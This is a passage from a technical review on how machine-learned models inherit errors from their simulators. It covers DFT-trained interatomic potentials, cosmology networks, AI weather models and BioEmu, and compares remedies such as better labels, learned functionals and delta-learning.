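| Liquid | Measured | Predicted | Range of the five functionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium (378 K) | 0.93 | 0.97 ± 0.03 | 0.91–0.97 |
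| Gallium (326 K) | 6.08 | 6.01 ± 0.22 | 5.72–6.17 |
| Manganese | 5.97 | 5.24 ± 1.78 | 5.30–8.33 |
| Chromium | 6.27 | 4.83 ± 1.64 | 4.77–6.95 |
| Gallium arsenide | 5.71 | 4.96 ± 0.24 | 4.54–5.21 |

Larger predicted uncertainties generally went with larger errors. For chromium, for example, the functionals give densities that differ by more than 2 g/cm³, and the prediction is too low by 1.44 g/cm³. Someone with only the r2SCAN-D3 potential would have received a similar density with no indication that it was wrong.

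The team listed densities for 24 combinations of liquid and temperature, not counting arsenic. The measured value was within one standard deviation of the prediction in 11 of them and within two in 23. Well-calibrated error bars would give about 16 and 23, so the team's were somewhat too short. They were still far more useful than error bars that measure only the distance from DFT.

The central member's root-mean-square error in density was 0.44 g/cm³, the same as that of r2SCAN-D3, the best single functional, and lower than PBE's 0.56. Calibration therefore added error bars without making the predictions more or less accurate than the best functional's. Another member had a lower error, 0.35, but Kellner and colleagues warn that this may be luck, and nobody could have known to choose that member without the measurements.

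The method did less well on the cohesive energies in its own calibration data, where it underestimated the errors by about a factor of two when the predicted uncertainty was small. The team also removed potassium, rubidium, strontium, caesium and barium, because the networks only include atoms within 4.5 Å, which is too short a range for these metals.

The density scores exclude liquid arsenic because three of the five functionals made it expand until its density was a small fraction of the real value. Excluding it probably helped the single functionals' scores more than the ensemble's, since the ensemble predicted 4.50 ± 1.11 g/cm³ against a measured 5.05.

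Some of the disagreement between the five potentials also comes from the networks rather than the functionals. The PBE potential's errors in atomization and cohesive energies were about twice those of PBE itself. The potentials were trained on three different datasets, which adds differences unrelated to the functional. They also all started from a network trained on OMat24, so they may share some fit errors.

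### What gallium reveals about how DFT fails

The team also compared the structure of each liquid with experiment, using the radial distribution function. For gallium at 326 K, the five members gave different curves that all crossed at the same few distances, where the error bars nearly vanished. The measured curve passed through the same points.

Crossings like these appear when a liquid is a mixture of two kinds of local arrangement. If a fraction p of the atoms have surroundings of type A and the rest have type B, the overall curve is

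g(r) = p × g_A(r) + (1 − p) × g_B(r)

At any distance where g_A and g_B are equal, p has no effect. Members with the same two arrangements but different values of p will therefore agree at exactly those distances. The team found this pattern when they sorted the atoms by their surroundings. Two members gave liquids dominated by opposite types, while the other three gave mixtures. The measured curve was close to the curve from one of the first two.

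Kellner and colleagues conclude that DFT's main failure in gallium is getting the proportions of the two arrangements wrong. A small energy error can cause this. If we treat the arrangements as two states separated by an energy ΔE, their ratio depends on exp(−ΔE/kT), where kT is 28 meV at this temperature. An error of 28 meV in ΔE would change the ratio by a factor of 2.7. Antimony, tin and chromium have similar crossings, but the team analyzed only gallium in detail.

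### Errors that all the functionals share

Comparing functionals can't reveal an error that they all make. The shared error cancels when one functional's result is subtracted from another's, so it adds nothing to the variance, just as in an ensemble trained on one simulator. Every weighted combination of the functionals also contains the full error, because the weights add up to one.

For example, take a compound with a true formation energy of −1.50 eV per atom, for which three functionals give −1.39, −1.38 and −1.37. Their average is −1.38 and their standard deviation is 0.01, so the real error of 0.12 is twelve times the apparent uncertainty. Unequal weights hardly help. The combined prediction is

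−1.38 + 0.01 × (w₃ − w₁)

and reaching −1.50 would require w₁ to exceed w₃ by 12. If the outer two functionals were 0.2 eV apart for some other compound, the same weights would shift its energy by 1.2 eV. A distribution wide enough to cover the shared error here would give uselessly wide error bars elsewhere.

Calibration against experiment helps when shared errors tend to be large where the functionals also disagree, because the fit then widens all the error bars. It can't help when the functionals agree closely but are all far off. Kellner and colleagues removed two such cases from their calibration data as outliers, the bulk moduli of carbon and vanadium, for which the predicted variance was low but the actual errors were large. They removed the molecule Li₂ for a similar reason. This made the fit more stable, but it also removed some of the clearest examples of errors the method misses,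 so the remaining data make the method look more reliable than it is.

Gallium arsenide in the table above is probably another example. All five functionals underestimate the liquid's density, and the error is about three times the predicted standard deviation. They come from closely related families, because only those had large enough public datasets.

The best-known shared error concerns carbon monoxide on platinum, a standard test case in catalyst research. In experiments, the molecule binds directly on top of a platinum atom. Patra, Peng and colleagues (2018), in *Re-thinking CO adsorption on transition-metal surfaces*, found that several functionals instead predict stronger binding in the hollow between three atoms, by 0.35 eV for LDA, 0.27 eV for PBEsol and 0.15 eV for PBE. These values have a mean of 0.26 eV and a standard deviation of 0.10 eV. If we treated them as a normal distribution,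 we would put the probability that the hollow is the right site above 99%. Adding SCAN, which favours the hollow by only 0.02 eV, widens the spread, but all four functionals still predict the wrong site.

Patra and colleagues trace the mistake to self-interaction error, which places an empty energy level of the molecule too low. Too many electrons then flow into it from the metal, which strengthens the bond in the hollow more than the bond on top. Hybrid functionals reduce the problem but don't always solve it. Stroppa, Termentzidis and colleagues (2007) found in *CO adsorption on metal surfaces* that two hybrid functionals predicted the right site on copper and rhodium but not on platinum.

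An ensemble does sometimes give a warning in such cases. For carbon monoxide on a different copper surface, the error bar that Mortensen and colleagues calculated was too wide to determine the preferred site. But they pointed out that all functionals of the type they used lack long-range van der Waals forces, so the error bars would be unrealistic wherever those forces matter.

### Checks with a different kind of method

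Finding a shared error requires a measurement or a calculation that doesn't depend on the same approximations. Three such calculation methods are in common use. Coupled cluster builds the wave function of all the electrons by adding corrections for electrons that move singly, in pairs and in threes. Quantum Monte Carlo samples the electrons' positions at random. The random-phase approximation (RPA) calculates correlation from the electrons' collective response, using both empty and filled energy levels, and includes dispersion without a fitted term.

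*Practical and accurate density functionals for transition-metal heterogeneous catalysis* (Shi and Berkelbach, 2026) reports that the random phase approximation (RPA) predicts carbon monoxide binds most stably on top of a metal atom on platinum, copper and rhodium, by 0.16 to 0.50 eV.

Coupled cluster settled a similar dispute about nitric oxide on magnesium oxide, for which DFT studies had proposed six different arrangements. *An accurate and efficient framework for modelling the surface chemistry of ionic materials* (Shi, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) showed that for each of the six, at least one functional gives a binding energy that agrees with experiment, so a match with the measured energy couldn't identify the right arrangement. Its coupled-cluster calculations showed that the molecules bind in pairs and that the alternatives are at least 80 meV less stable. Infrared and magnetic measurements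 also point to pairs.

The drawback is the amount of computation. Shi and colleagues reduced it by treating a small cluster of atoms accurately and representing the rest of the crystal by electric charges. Even so, one binding energy for carbon monoxide on magnesium oxide took about 600 processor-hours. RPA takes almost ten times as many, coupled cluster on the full repeating surface almost a hundred times, and quantum Monte Carlo more than a thousand times. The cluster approach also works only for ionic materials, and the standard form of coupled cluster can't treat metals, so this approach can't be used for the platinum problem.

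A machine-learned potential trained on these calculations can run a long simulation, as is already done with DFT. Advincula, Litman and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Is DFT for Solid-Liquid Interfaces?*, trained separate potentials on RPA and on a wide range of functionals, then simulated water on graphene with each. Each method's simulations took about six million steps, far too many to run with RPA itself. The functionals' predictions of friction between the water and the graphene ranged from 65% below the RPA value to 230% above it.

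All but one functional made the sideways forces between the water and the graphene fade more slowly than RPA did. Averaging the functionals would therefore give a biased answer, and their spread alone wouldn't show the direction of the bias.

A single accurate energy would not have been an adequate check here, because a functional's accuracy for one water molecule on graphene did not correlate significantly with its overall score for the liquid. The RPA calculations also needed strict settings, since with a smaller basis set they were only marginally better than the best hybrid functionals.

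RPA tends to underestimate how strongly molecules bind. Shi and colleagues found an average error of 58 meV in its binding energies on magnesium oxide, compared with about 25 meV for the best ordinary functionals across a wider set of surfaces. RPA is also not fully independent of DFT, because most RPA calculations start from electron orbitals calculated with PBE. Shi and Berkelbach report average energy barrier errors of 0.55 eV for PBE and 0.88 eV for RPA based on PBE in two reactions where nitrogen molecules split on ruthenium. They conclude that RPA inherited PBE's error and made it worse.

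Coupled cluster and quantum Monte Carlo start from very different approximations, so their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between similar methods. They agree for carbon monoxide and water on magnesium oxide, but not for some large molecules held together by dispersion, where the right answer is still unknown.

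## Is the same pattern seen with simulators in other sciences?

Neural networks that learn from simulated galaxies, weather and proteins also inherit errors, but in different ways. A potential trained on DFT learns from realistic atomic positions labelled with slightly wrong energies. Networks that infer the properties of the universe from simulated galaxies have labels that are exactly right, because researchers chose those properties before running the simulation, but the simulated galaxies differ from real ones. Weather and protein models learn from a mixture of simulation and measurement, and their errors depend on what the measurements cover.

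### Cosmology

Cosmologists want to measure Ωm, the fraction of the universe's energy that is in matter, and σ8, which describes how strongly matter clumps. A simulation starts from chosen values of both and produces galaxies. A neural network can learn to infer both values from the simulated galaxies, and astronomers could then apply it to a real survey.

Gravity is comparatively easy to simulate, but stars form and explode, and black holes heat the gas around them, on scales too small for cosmological simulations to resolve. The programs approximate these processes with formulas called subgrid models, which play a similar role to the functional in DFT. CAMELS, a project that has run thousands of small simulations, includes several alternative subgrid models, so researchers can train a network on one and test it on another.

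The first results were encouraging. *Robust marginalization of baryonic effects for cosmological inference at the field level* (2021) describes a network trained on maps of total mass from 900 simulations in the IllustrisTNG suite. On maps from another suite, SIMBA, the network's average errors were 3.9% for Ωm and 2.6% for σ8, about the same as on IllustrisTNG.

*The CAMELS project* (2023) reports that a network trained on IllustrisTNG still inferred Ωm correctly when tested on a third suite, ASTRID, but its values of σ8 were biased. This was hard to foresee because ASTRID's maps resemble IllustrisTNG's more closely than SIMBA's do. The paper speculates that the network relied on a complex feature, possibly a numerical one, that IllustrisTNG and SIMBA share.

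Galaxies are a harder test than maps of total mass, because the subgrid model helps determine how many galaxies form. In *The CAMELS-CROCODILE Simulation Suite*, Nagamine, Oku and colleagues (2026) tested a network that takes galaxies' positions and line-of-sight velocities as inputs. Another team had developed it on 1,024 IllustrisTNG simulations. They applied it, without retraining, to 201 new simulations with an independent subgrid model. The table gives the root-mean-square errors and the mean χ², which is the average of the squared error divided by the square of the network's predicted uncertainty. If the predicted uncertainties were right, the mean χ² would be about 1.

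| | IllustrisTNG test set | All 201 new simulations | 155 with no more galaxies than the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in Ωm | 0.035 | 0.132 | 0.053 |
| Error in σ8 | 0.093 | 0.124 | 0.107 |
| Mean χ² for Ωm | not listed | 30 | 4.6 |
| Mean χ² for σ8 | not listed | 25 | 22 |

On the new simulations, always predicting the average value would have been slightly more accurate than the network. A mean χ² of 25 implies that the errors were typically about five times the stated uncertainty. These averages already exclude three simulations with χ² above 1,000 for each parameter.

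The network's worst errors in Ωm came from the 46 simulations with more galaxies than any in the training data. In several of them, it estimated Ωm at 0.07 to 0.12 when the true value was between about 0.35 and 0.5. To find out why, Nagamine and colleagues changed one setting of the simulation, which raised the number of galaxies from 5,100 to 9,200 without changing Ωm or σ8. The network's estimate of σ8 rose from 0.74 to 0.89, and its estimate of Ωm fell from 0.34 to 0.31. The much larger underestimates of Ωm in the simulations with the most galaxies are the same response, extended far beyond the range of the training data.

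That part of the failure is extrapolation, which a wider training set might fix. The σ8 errors are closer to inherited error, because they persist inside the training range. A plausible explanation is that the network learned how galaxy numbers depend on σ8 in IllustrisTNG, and that this relationship differs in the new simulations. But in 27 simulations with the new subgrid model at its standard settings, the network's estimates were nearly unbiased and its stated uncertainties were about right.

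Estimates of Ωm seem to transfer better between simulation suites when the network can use information that depends mostly on gravity. Baldwin, Genel and Villaescusa-Navarro (2026), in *Inductive Biases in Field-Level Cosmological Inference from Galaxy Catalogs*, trained networks on one suite and tested them on others. Networks that used only the galaxies' velocities, which come directly from gravity, had an average error in Ωm of about 18% within a suite and 25% across suites. Networks that also used the distances between galaxies had errors of about 10% within a suite and 10–17% across suites. The networks that treated the galaxies as an unordered list gave no useful estimate of σ8, even within a suite. The velocities were exact, whereas astronomers have to estimate them from noisy data.

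Giving a network more data can make it transfer less well to other simulation suites. *On the effects of parameters on galaxy properties in CAMELS* (2025) describes an earlier study that used ten galaxies instead of one. Predictions improved considerably on the suite the network was trained on, but accuracy fell even more on other suites than it had with a single galaxy.

Differences in numerical methods can also cause errors, as differences in subgrid models do. *Field-Level Comparison and Robustness Analysis of Cosmological N-body Simulations* (2025) compares programs that simulate gravity alone. A network trained on output from one program, Gadget, was more than 20% off for both Ωm and σ8 on output from another, Ramses. Its bias was no worse on IllustrisTNG, which includes gas and stars, so the numerical method can matter as much as the missing physics.

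Like the comparisons of PBE with r2SCAN, all these tests compare one simulation with another, so they can't show which simulator is closest to the real universe.

### Weather

Most AI weather models learn from a reanalysis, a record of past weather that combines observations with a forecast model, which fills in the places and times that nobody observed. The usual choice is ERA5, which gives winds on a quarter-degree grid, with points about 28 km apart at the equator. The strongest winds in a tropical cyclone blow in a narrow ring around the eye, and a grid this coarse smooths them out.

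*Global Forecasting of Tropical Cyclone Intensity Using Neural Weather Models* (2025) compares ERA5 with IBTrACS, an archive of storm positions and strengths recorded by forecasting agencies. ERA5 doesn't fully capture the storms' intensity, although it captures central pressure somewhat better than wind. Part of the difference arises because the agencies and ERA5 define wind speed differently. Even so, the paper concludes that models trained to imitate ERA5 cannot directly produce intensities that agree with the archive.

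The forecasts have the same weakness. *AIFS-TC* (Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models predict the paths of tropical cyclones better than physics-based models do, but "tend to dramatically underestimate intensity". A storm's path depends largely on winds over a much wider area, which a coarse grid can represent. A model can therefore predict one property of a storm very well and another poorly, even when it learned both from the same data.

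ERA5 may not be the only cause. A model trained to minimise squared error tends to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If the storm could be in several places, that average is a broad, weak storm, even if every storm in the training data has the right strength. This fit error would add to the inherited one.

Allen and colleagues added a simple correction to the output of AIFS-Single, an open-source AI weather model. The corrected forecasts of maximum wind and minimum pressure were competitive with the best operational ones from 12 hours to seven days ahead, including for storms that strengthened rapidly. So the uncorrected output must have contained useful information about how strong the storms would be, even though the predicted winds were too weak.

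Google DeepMind's hurricane model learns from records of observed storms as well as from reanalysis. Its forecasts of storms' paths and strength have compared well with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the storm records, because the model differs from others in more than its training data. But it does show that AI models don't have to forecast storms that are too weak.

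### Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up and then keeps moving between several shapes. Molecular dynamics simulates this motion using a force field, a formula for the forces between atoms that takes far less computation than DFT. Different force fields give different predictions of how much time a protein spends in each shape.

*Scalable emulation of protein equilibrium ensembles with generative deep learning* (Lewis, Hempel and colleagues, 2025) introduced BioEmu, a Microsoft model that generates a protein's possible shapes directly. The team trained it first on the AlphaFold Database, a collection of structures predicted by another AI model, and then on more than 200 milliseconds of molecular dynamics simulation. Finally, they adjusted it using measured stabilities for 502,442 mutant sequences derived from 361 natural or designed proteins.

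A protein's stability determines how often it is folded. If ΔG is the free energy of the folded state minus that of the unfolded state, then

folded / unfolded = exp(−ΔG / kT)

In the third stage, BioEmu quickly generates a batch of structures for a sequence. The training program computes how folded they are on average, compares the result with the value that the stability measurement implies, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. The method needs no measured structures, so it can use very large sets of stability data.

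BioEmu's predicted stabilities for mutants of 95 other proteins were off by less than 0.9 kcal/mol on average. At room temperature kT is about 0.6 kcal/mol, so an error of 0.9 kcal/mol changes the predicted ratio of folded to unfolded molecules by a factor of about 4.5. BioEmu's error against simulation was also 0.9 kcal/mol, on a test set of 17 protein domains. Lewis and colleagues note that two force fields typically differ by about this much. Matching one force field much more closely would therefore mean learning its particular errors.

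BioEmu sometimes comes closer to experiment than simulation does. For the protein CD9, earlier simulations predicted a closed shape that no experiment has found. This shape was unstable in BioEmu. BioEmu's closed structures differed from the measured one by 1.9 Å, compared with 4.6 Å for the closest simulated structure. This is only one protein, but it shows that a model with several sources of training data doesn't have to repeat every error of its simulator.

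BioEmu also has a bias that the measurements did not remove. In *Assessing the Performance of BioEmu in Understanding Protein Dynamics*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) tested BioEmu on ten proteins that change shape when they bind a smaller molecule. When nothing is bound, the unbound shape should be more stable. BioEmu produced both shapes for nine of the ten proteins, but most of its structures resembled the bound shape.

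Zha and colleagues trace this to the first stage of training, because similar proteins in the AlphaFold Database show the same preference. If so, BioEmu inherited this error from another AI model's predictions, not from the force field. Their evidence is that the two sets of structures resemble each other, and nobody retrained the model without the first stage to check. Lewis and colleagues had noticed a similar preference in their own tests and suspected that it arose because experimenters have often published many structures of a protein with different molecules bound but only one or a few with nothing bound.

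The stability measurements could hardly have corrected this. They show how often a protein is folded, but both shapes are folded, so a model could match every measured stability and still have the wrong balance between the two.

*BioEmu2* (Gastegger, Foster and colleagues, 2026), the successor to BioEmu released in November 2026, also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules. It learned equilibrium shapes from simulations with Amber force fields, and its free energies differ from simulated ones by 0.7 to 1.2 kcal/mol. Those figures measure agreement with simulation, not experiment. The team hasn't yet adjusted BioEmu2 to measured stabilities, and thinks this is probably why the original BioEmu still does better on single proteins.

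BioEmu2 can also predict how molecules move over time. In one test, it generated 500 trajectories, each 6.5 milliseconds long, of a flexible protein fragment and a partner it could bind to, and 78% ended in binding. But nearly all the training data on motion came from simulations of at most one microsecond, which is 6,500 times shorter. Gastegger and colleagues advise treating predictions of such slow processes as "qualitative hypotheses" until experiments confirm them.

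BioEmu has no confidence estimate, so a user would not see either the force-field errors or the bias towards bound shapes. Lewis and colleagues explain that a confidence estimate is hard to train, partly because no dataset contains the right answers for all the properties people might calculate.

### Detecting data that the simulator can't produce

The cosmology networks are an example of simulation-based inference, in which researchers run a simulator with many parameter values and train a network to infer the parameters from the output, usually with an uncertainty. If the real data are unlike anything in the training set, the network still returns an answer. Its training did not calibrate the uncertainty for such data, so the uncertainty can easily be too narrow.

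*Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (2024) describes a test that warns of this situation. One network compresses each dataset into a short list of numbers, called a summary, and a second network estimates the parameters from the summary. During training, an extra term in the loss pushes the summaries of simulated data towards a known distribution, such as a bell curve centred on zero.

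After training, the user runs the real data through the first network and checks whether the summaries fit that distribution. The measure of mismatch is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD² = average k(s, s′) + average k(r, r′) − 2 × average k(s, r)

Here s and s′ are summaries of simulated data, and r and r′ are summaries of real data. The function k measures how similar two summaries are, from close to 1 when they nearly coincide to close to 0 when they are far apart. If the real and simulated summaries follow the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the score is near zero. If the real summaries lie far from the simulated ones, the last average is almost zero and the score is high.

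To decide what counts as high, the user can calculate the same score for fresh batches of simulated data. It would be reasonable to issue a warning if the real data scores higher than 95% of these batches.

The test can't detect a wrong simulator that produces realistic data. Suppose a simulator generates each measurement as a parameter θ plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, but the real instrument also adds 0.5 to every reading. If the true θ is 2, the real data look exactly like simulated data with θ = 2.5, so their summaries fall in the normal range and the test gives no warning. From 100 measurements, the network would estimate θ as 2.5 ± 0.1, five standard deviations from the truth. This is the ambiguity between parameter and discrepancy in the Kennedy–O'Hagan model, and more measurements wouldn't resolve it.

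*Misspecification-robust Sequential Neural Likelihood for Simulation-based Inference* (2023) presents a method that detects a mismatch and also corrects for it. But the method is designed for simulators that can't reproduce the summaries of the real data at any parameter value. The simulator with the missing 0.5 can reproduce them at θ = 2.5, so this method wouldn't help either.

In the galaxy results, a crude check of this kind, comparing the number of galaxies with the range in the training data, would have flagged the 46 simulations responsible for the worst errors in Ωm. It would have passed the other 155, where the errors in σ8 were still almost five times the stated uncertainty. A summary with more information than the galaxy count might have caught some of these, but Nagamine and colleagues didn't try one.

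For a machine-learned potential, the test would miss nearly all of the functional's error. The potential's inputs are atomic positions, which are close to the same in real and simulated crystals. They would resemble the training data however wrong the DFT energies were.

### Measuring the gap from past cases

Finding errors of this kind requires comparing the simulator's output with real outcomes. *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (Lin, Wang and Iyengar, 2025) presents a way to do this without access to the simulator's inner workings. Its example is a language model that simulates people's answers to survey questions.

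For each past question, the method compares the simulated answers with those of real people. Only a limited number of people answered, so the true distribution of opinion is uncertain. The method therefore uses whichever distribution is furthest from the simulated answers while still reasonably compatible with the sample, which gives a cautious estimate of the gap. Sorting these estimates produces a curve that shows how large the gap gets for any given share of questions, whereas an average would hide the occasional large errors of a usually accurate simulator.

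The curve also gives a bound for new questions. If each set of compatible distributions has a 50% chance of containing the true one, and there are very many past questions, the 95th percentile of the cautious gaps is a valid bound for at least 90% of new questions. With 1,000 past questions, the paper's formula guarantees only about 55%, though the actual share would usually be higher.

Lin and colleagues tested four language models against the World Values Survey, a large international study of people's beliefs. They give examples in which several models did worse than picking answers at random.

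The same method could use compounds with measured energies as its past cases, but its guarantee depends on new cases coming from the same population as the old ones. As with conformal prediction, that condition is doubtful for a search through compounds that nobody has made.

### What determines how much error a model inherits

How much of a simulator's error a model keeps depends on whether its training data includes real measurements, how often its predictions are checked against real events, and whether there are other simulators to compare.

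| Field | Measurements in training | Tests by real events | Rival simulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | Usually none | Rare, since someone has to make the compound | Several functionals, many of them closely related |
| Cosmology | None in the networks above | Very rare | Several suites, some with similar subgrid models |
| Weather | Observations in the reanalysis, and sometimes storm records | Daily | Forecast models from several national centres |
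| Proteins | Stabilities, and structures indirectly | Occasional, through laboratory experiments | Several force fields |

Measurements correct a model's inherited errors only in the quantities they contain information about. The observations in ERA5 are good enough for predicting a storm's path but not its peak winds, just as BioEmu's stability data can't determine the balance between two folded shapes. A model trained on many measurements can therefore still have an inherited error in the property a user cares about.

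Frequent tests help because researchers can't correct an error until they notice it. Forecasters find out within days how strong a storm became, and they see many more storms each season, whereas cosmologists have only one universe to observe. Other observations already give Ωm and σ8 to within a few percent, so a very large error in a network's estimates would be obvious. But if researchers adjusted the network until it agreed with those values, its results would no longer be an independent measurement.

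When real tests are rare, comparing simulators matters more, and it is most useful when the simulators differ in the parts most likely to be wrong. Nagamine and colleagues note that IllustrisTNG, SIMBA and ASTRID all model the winds that blow gas out of galaxies using large-scale properties of the galaxy or its surroundings. Their developers also tuned them to similar observations of present-day galaxies. A network could work on all three and still fail on real galaxies, much as several functionals agree on the wrong binding site for carbon monoxide on platinum.

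## How can inherited error be reduced, and what does it cost?

Removing an inherited error requires information from outside the original simulator, because more labels from that simulator will contain the same error. Modellers have tried more accurate calculations, learned corrections and direct fits to measurements. Each reduces the average error in published tests but can also introduce errors that the original model didn't have.

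### Replacing the labels

The simplest remedy is to train on labels from a more accurate functional. PFP v8, which Preferred Networks described in March 2026, is a good test of this because a single network learned from both a less accurate functional and a more accurate one. Shinagawa and colleagues trained it on about 60 million structures with PBE labels (some with a Hubbard U) and 3 million with labels from the more accurate r2SCAN, plus separate sets for molecules and for molecules on surfaces. A switch sets which functional the model reproduces.

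The r2SCAN set is small because r2SCAN calculations take longer and the team spent about one year on them, compared with five on the PBE data. At the same pace, recalculating all 60 million structures would have taken about 20 years. The r2SCAN mode also covers only 70 elements instead of 96.

The table gives the model's average errors against measurements in its two modes, without any fitted corrections:

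| Property | PBE mode | r2SCAN mode |
|---|---|---|
| Formation energy, 1,100 crystals | 162 meV per atom | 80 meV per atom |
| Surface energy, 8 metals | 0.45 J/m² | 0.27 J/m² |
| Melting point, 13 materials | 279 K | 133 K |

This is good evidence that much of the error in PBE mode was inherited. The two modes share a network and were evaluated on the same tests, so they differ mainly in their labels. If fit error had caused most of the PBE mode's error, switching to a functional with a twentieth as much data should not have halved it. Direct DFT calculations of surface energies show the same pattern, with PBE off by 0.43 J/m² and SCAN, the parent of r2SCAN, off by 0.25. Both errors are close to the model's.

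The team also tested the model on 1,263 energy differences from GMTKN55, a standard molecular benchmark whose reference values come from very accurate calculations. The model's r2SCAN mode, though an imperfect copy of that functional, had a weighted average error of 10.5 kcal/mol, compared with 14.6 kcal/mol for direct calculations with PBE, an older and less accurate functional.

Better labels did not help everywhere. In both PBE and r2SCAN modes, the predicted melting points were about 830 K for gold and 1,570 K for platinum, each roughly 500 K too low. Shinagawa and colleagues attribute the platinum error to the fit alone, because an earlier direct calculation with a functional of PBE's type had reproduced platinum's melting point. They attribute the gold error to both the fit and the functional. Silicon's predicted melting point was too low in PBE mode (1,421 K) and too high in r2SCAN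 mode (1,859 K), compared with a measured value of about 1,687 K.

Preferred Networks sells access to the model through an online service called Matlantis, and its own team chose and ran these tests. But independent work supports the main result. *Correcting DFT formation energies towards experimental accuracy using foundational MLIPs* (Reents, Bercx and Pizzi, 2026) compared calculated formation energies with measured ones. Energies calculated with PBEsol were off by 178 meV per atom on average. Taking the energies for the same crystal structures from PET-OMATPES, a potential trained on r2SCAN data, reduced the error to 85 meV per atom without any new DFT calculations.

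A shared network can apply what it learned from one functional's labels to predictions for another. In an early version of PFP, the labels from a third functional included no compounds of lithium or sodium, but the model still gave physically reasonable results for them in that mode because it had learned about these elements from PBE data. This transfer makes a small dataset more useful, but where r2SCAN labels are scarce, a prediction in r2SCAN mode may partly be an extrapolation from PBE and could reintroduce some of PBE's error.

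A newer functional has its own errors. r2SCAN is less accurate than PBE for the magnetisation of iron and for the formation energies of compounds made only of transition metals. Someone who designs magnetic alloys could lose accuracy by switching to r2SCAN, even though average accuracy across all materials improves.

### Going beyond r2SCAN

Public r2SCAN datasets such as MatPES consist mostly of crystals and slightly disturbed versions of them, so they contain few surfaces or molecules. OMol25 covers molecules rather than crystals. Its labels come from ωB97M-V, a hybrid functional that is very accurate for molecules. But it uses Hartree–Fock exchange mainly at long range, while the hybrids that work well for semiconductors use it at short range. This makes it hard to choose one hybrid for both molecules and solids, and hybrid calculations take much longer for crystals.

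Miret and colleagues argue for going further and training on coupled-cluster calculations. The extra computation is needed only once, because a trained potential runs equally fast whichever method produced its labels. But the computing time for standard coupled cluster grows as the seventh power of the number of electrons, so doubling the size of a system multiplies the time by 128, compared with 8 for ordinary DFT. Until recently, this limited the method to small molecules.

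A learned functional uses such calculations differently. Instead of training a potential on them, modellers train a network to replace the approximate formula for Exc inside DFT. The best-known example is Skala, from Microsoft Research, which Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, introduced. Skala calculates

Exc = −C × ∫ (n↑^(4/3) + n↓^(4/3)) × f dr

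where n↑ and n↓ are the densities of electrons with each spin, C is a known constant and the network supplies the factor f. The network starts from the same ingredients as r2SCAN, but it also combines information from different points around each atom. This lets it learn some of the effects that hybrids get from Hartree–Fock exchange, without their extra computing time.

The current version, Skala-1.1, learned from about 400,000 energy differences, most of them calculated at coupled-cluster quality. Training had two stages because a DFT program evaluates a functional repeatedly, adjusting the density until the energy stops falling. Luise and colleagues first trained the network on fixed densities from an older functional, then trained it briefly on the densities that Skala itself produced.

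Skala's weighted average error on GMTKN55 is 2.8 kcal/mol, compared with 3.2 for the best hybrid it was tested against. Its training set excludes molecules that also appear in the benchmark, apart from those with only one or two atoms. Skala still has a self-interaction error. On a subset of problems chosen to expose this error, it is off by 12.7 kcal/mol, while the best hybrid is off by 8.7. It also relies on a separate dispersion correction.

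It is less certain that this accuracy carries over to solids. In September 2026, Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues ran the unchanged Skala-1.1 on crystals, although its training data contained none (*Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange–correlation functional in CP2K*). For 13 forms of ice, the energies that hold the crystals together differed from quantum Monte Carlo values by an average of 1.2 kJ/mol. Band gaps for 15 materials were off by an average of 0.43 eV, about as good as with common hybrids. But the predicted crystals were systematically too small, so Skala seems to bind atoms in solids too strongly, the opposite of PBE's usual error. A potential trained on Skala's results for solids would inherit this bias.

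More training data from solids might fix it. *Machine-learned exchange-correlation functionals for molecules, solids, and reactive surfaces* (2026) notes that accurate reference data are much harder to get for solids than for molecules, and presents a learned functional designed for both. *Beyond the Ground State* (November 2026) recommends careful tests of learned functionals outside their training domain, since an earlier one, DM21, had trouble converging for transition metals. As of late 2026, learned functionals are a strong option for molecules of the lighter elements but remain unproven for the crystals that most materials searches cover.

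### Learning the difference

A team that can't recalculate a whole database can keep the old energies and learn only what is wrong with them:

E_high = E_low + correction

In delta-learning, a model learns the difference between a rough energy, E_low, such as a PBE value, and a more accurate one, E_high, such as an r2SCAN or measured value. It trains on compounds for which both values exist. For a new compound, the user runs the quick calculation to get E_low and adds the predicted correction. Multi-fidelity training is the broader term for combining plentiful rough data with scarce accurate data. It can also mean giving the model E_low as an input.

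Gong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating DFT formation enthalpy calculations by multi-fidelity machine learning*, did both with 1,143 measured formation enthalpies. They kept a fifth of the compounds for testing, and on these the error in the Materials Project's energies, which already included fitted corrections, fell from 95.5 to 61.7 meV per atom.

Their data also explain why so few measurements were enough. The measured values had a standard deviation of 0.80 eV per atom, while the differences between DFT and experiment had one of only 0.17. The model explained 54% of the variance in the differences, which leaves a typical error of

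0.17 × √(1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.12 eV per atom

A model without DFT would have to explain about 98% of the variance in the measured values themselves to do as well. DFT provides most of the answer, so the measurements only have to supply the rest.

Reents and colleagues repeated this approach with 1,384 measured compounds and better starting points. They described each compound by the numbers that PET-OMATPES calculates internally on the way to its energy. These numbers depend on the crystal structure, so two structures of the same compound can get different corrections. The team split the data at random 30 times, each time training on 80% and testing on the rest:

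| Starting energies | Error before correction | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|
| PBEsol | 178 meV per atom | 52 meV per atom |
| r2SCAN potential | 85 meV per atom | 49 meV per atom |

Both end with an error near 50 meV per atom, although one started with twice the error of the other. This may be partly because the measurements have a typical uncertainty of about 25 meV per atom. A model that matched the measurements much more closely would probably be learning their errors too.

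These tests probably overstate performance somewhat. With a random split, many test compounds have close chemical relatives in the training set, but compounds in a search for new materials may not. Reents and colleagues also removed compounds for which DFT and experiment differed by more than 500 meV per atom. There were only 13, and some may have had bad measurements, but others may have been the cases that most needed correcting.

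Compared with uncorrected DFT, the correction also increased the error for 23% of the test compounds, by an average of 37 meV per atom. Fitted element corrections increased the error for 22%, but by an average of 107 meV per atom.

### When a correction spoils the cancellation

Energies above the hull pose a harder problem, because DFT's errors partly cancel between similar compounds and a learned correction's errors may not. Suppose the corrected formation energies have independent errors of 50 meV per atom. The error in a compound's energy relative to an equal mixture of two competitors would then be about

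√(50² + 50²/2) ≈ 61 meV per atom

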